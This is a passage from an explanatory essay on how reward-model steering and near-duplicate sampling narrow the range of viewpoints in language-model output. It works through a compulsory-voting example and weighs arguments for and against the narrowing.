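Near-duplicates can also distort the next reward if developers collect human comparisons on a sampler's output. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain that Borda scores depend on how many versions of each answer are among the candidates. Suppose 55% of people prefer a balanced essay to an essay for A, 60% prefer the balanced essay to one for C, and 65% prefer the essay for A to the one for C. With one essay of each kind, the balanced essay wins 57.5% of its comparisons and the essay for A wins 55%. If resampling produces four paraphrases of the essay for C, the essay for A moves ahead of the balanced one, 61% to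 59%, even though people's preferences haven't changed.

### Is narrowing a loss?

The best defence of narrowing is that much of what steering removes is worth removing. An unsteered model writes false claims, dangerous advice and incoherent essays, and a pluralist has no use for a wide range of bad answers. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) supports this defence by finding that, on open-ended questions, most of the apparent loss of diversity after fine-tuning comes from the removal of irrelevant or unhelpful content and from longer answers that combine the information in several of the original model's shorter ones.

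Matching a population can also be the wrong aim. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a distributionally pluralistic model repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and that a badly drawn Overton window leads to false balance. If nearly everyone agrees on a view for good reasons, the output should concentrate on that view.

The opposing argument is about scale. If a million people ask about compulsory voting, the unsteered model writes about 200,000 essays for C, but with a reward that favours A at β = 0.25, it writes about 6,700. Each reader of an essay for A gets a competent answer and can't tell what is missing. If several companies use the same reward model, switching chatbots may not help. For a value pluralist, more essays for A don't make up for the lost essays for C. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a person can make the right choice and still reasonably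 regret the rejected option, because its value was of a different kind.

Defenders of narrowing can rightly reply that scale alone proves nothing. If a million readers never see a false polling date, nobody has lost anything, so the argument from scale applies only to reasonable views. They can also reply that combined answers could show C to every reader, whereas the unsteered model argued for it to only one in five, but that depends on what models actually write. An average OvertonScore of 0.39 means that most viewpoints were missing from the combined answers too, so an operator can't assume that a reward has moved minority views into the remaining texts.

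The quality argument justifies removing bad texts, whatever view they take. For example, a reward may reject essays with invented turnout figures, and this may lower C's share if more of the essays for C contain them. But if C falls from 20% to under 1% because the reward gives A's conclusion a higher score, someone defending the result would have to show that C is unreasonable, and a reward score is no evidence of that. An operator can distinguish these cases by collecting pairs of essays for A and C that supporters of both views judge equally accurate and well written. If the reward still scores the essays for A consistently higher, it is selecting for the position, and a smaller β or resampling within each view would protect C without readmitting the bad essays.
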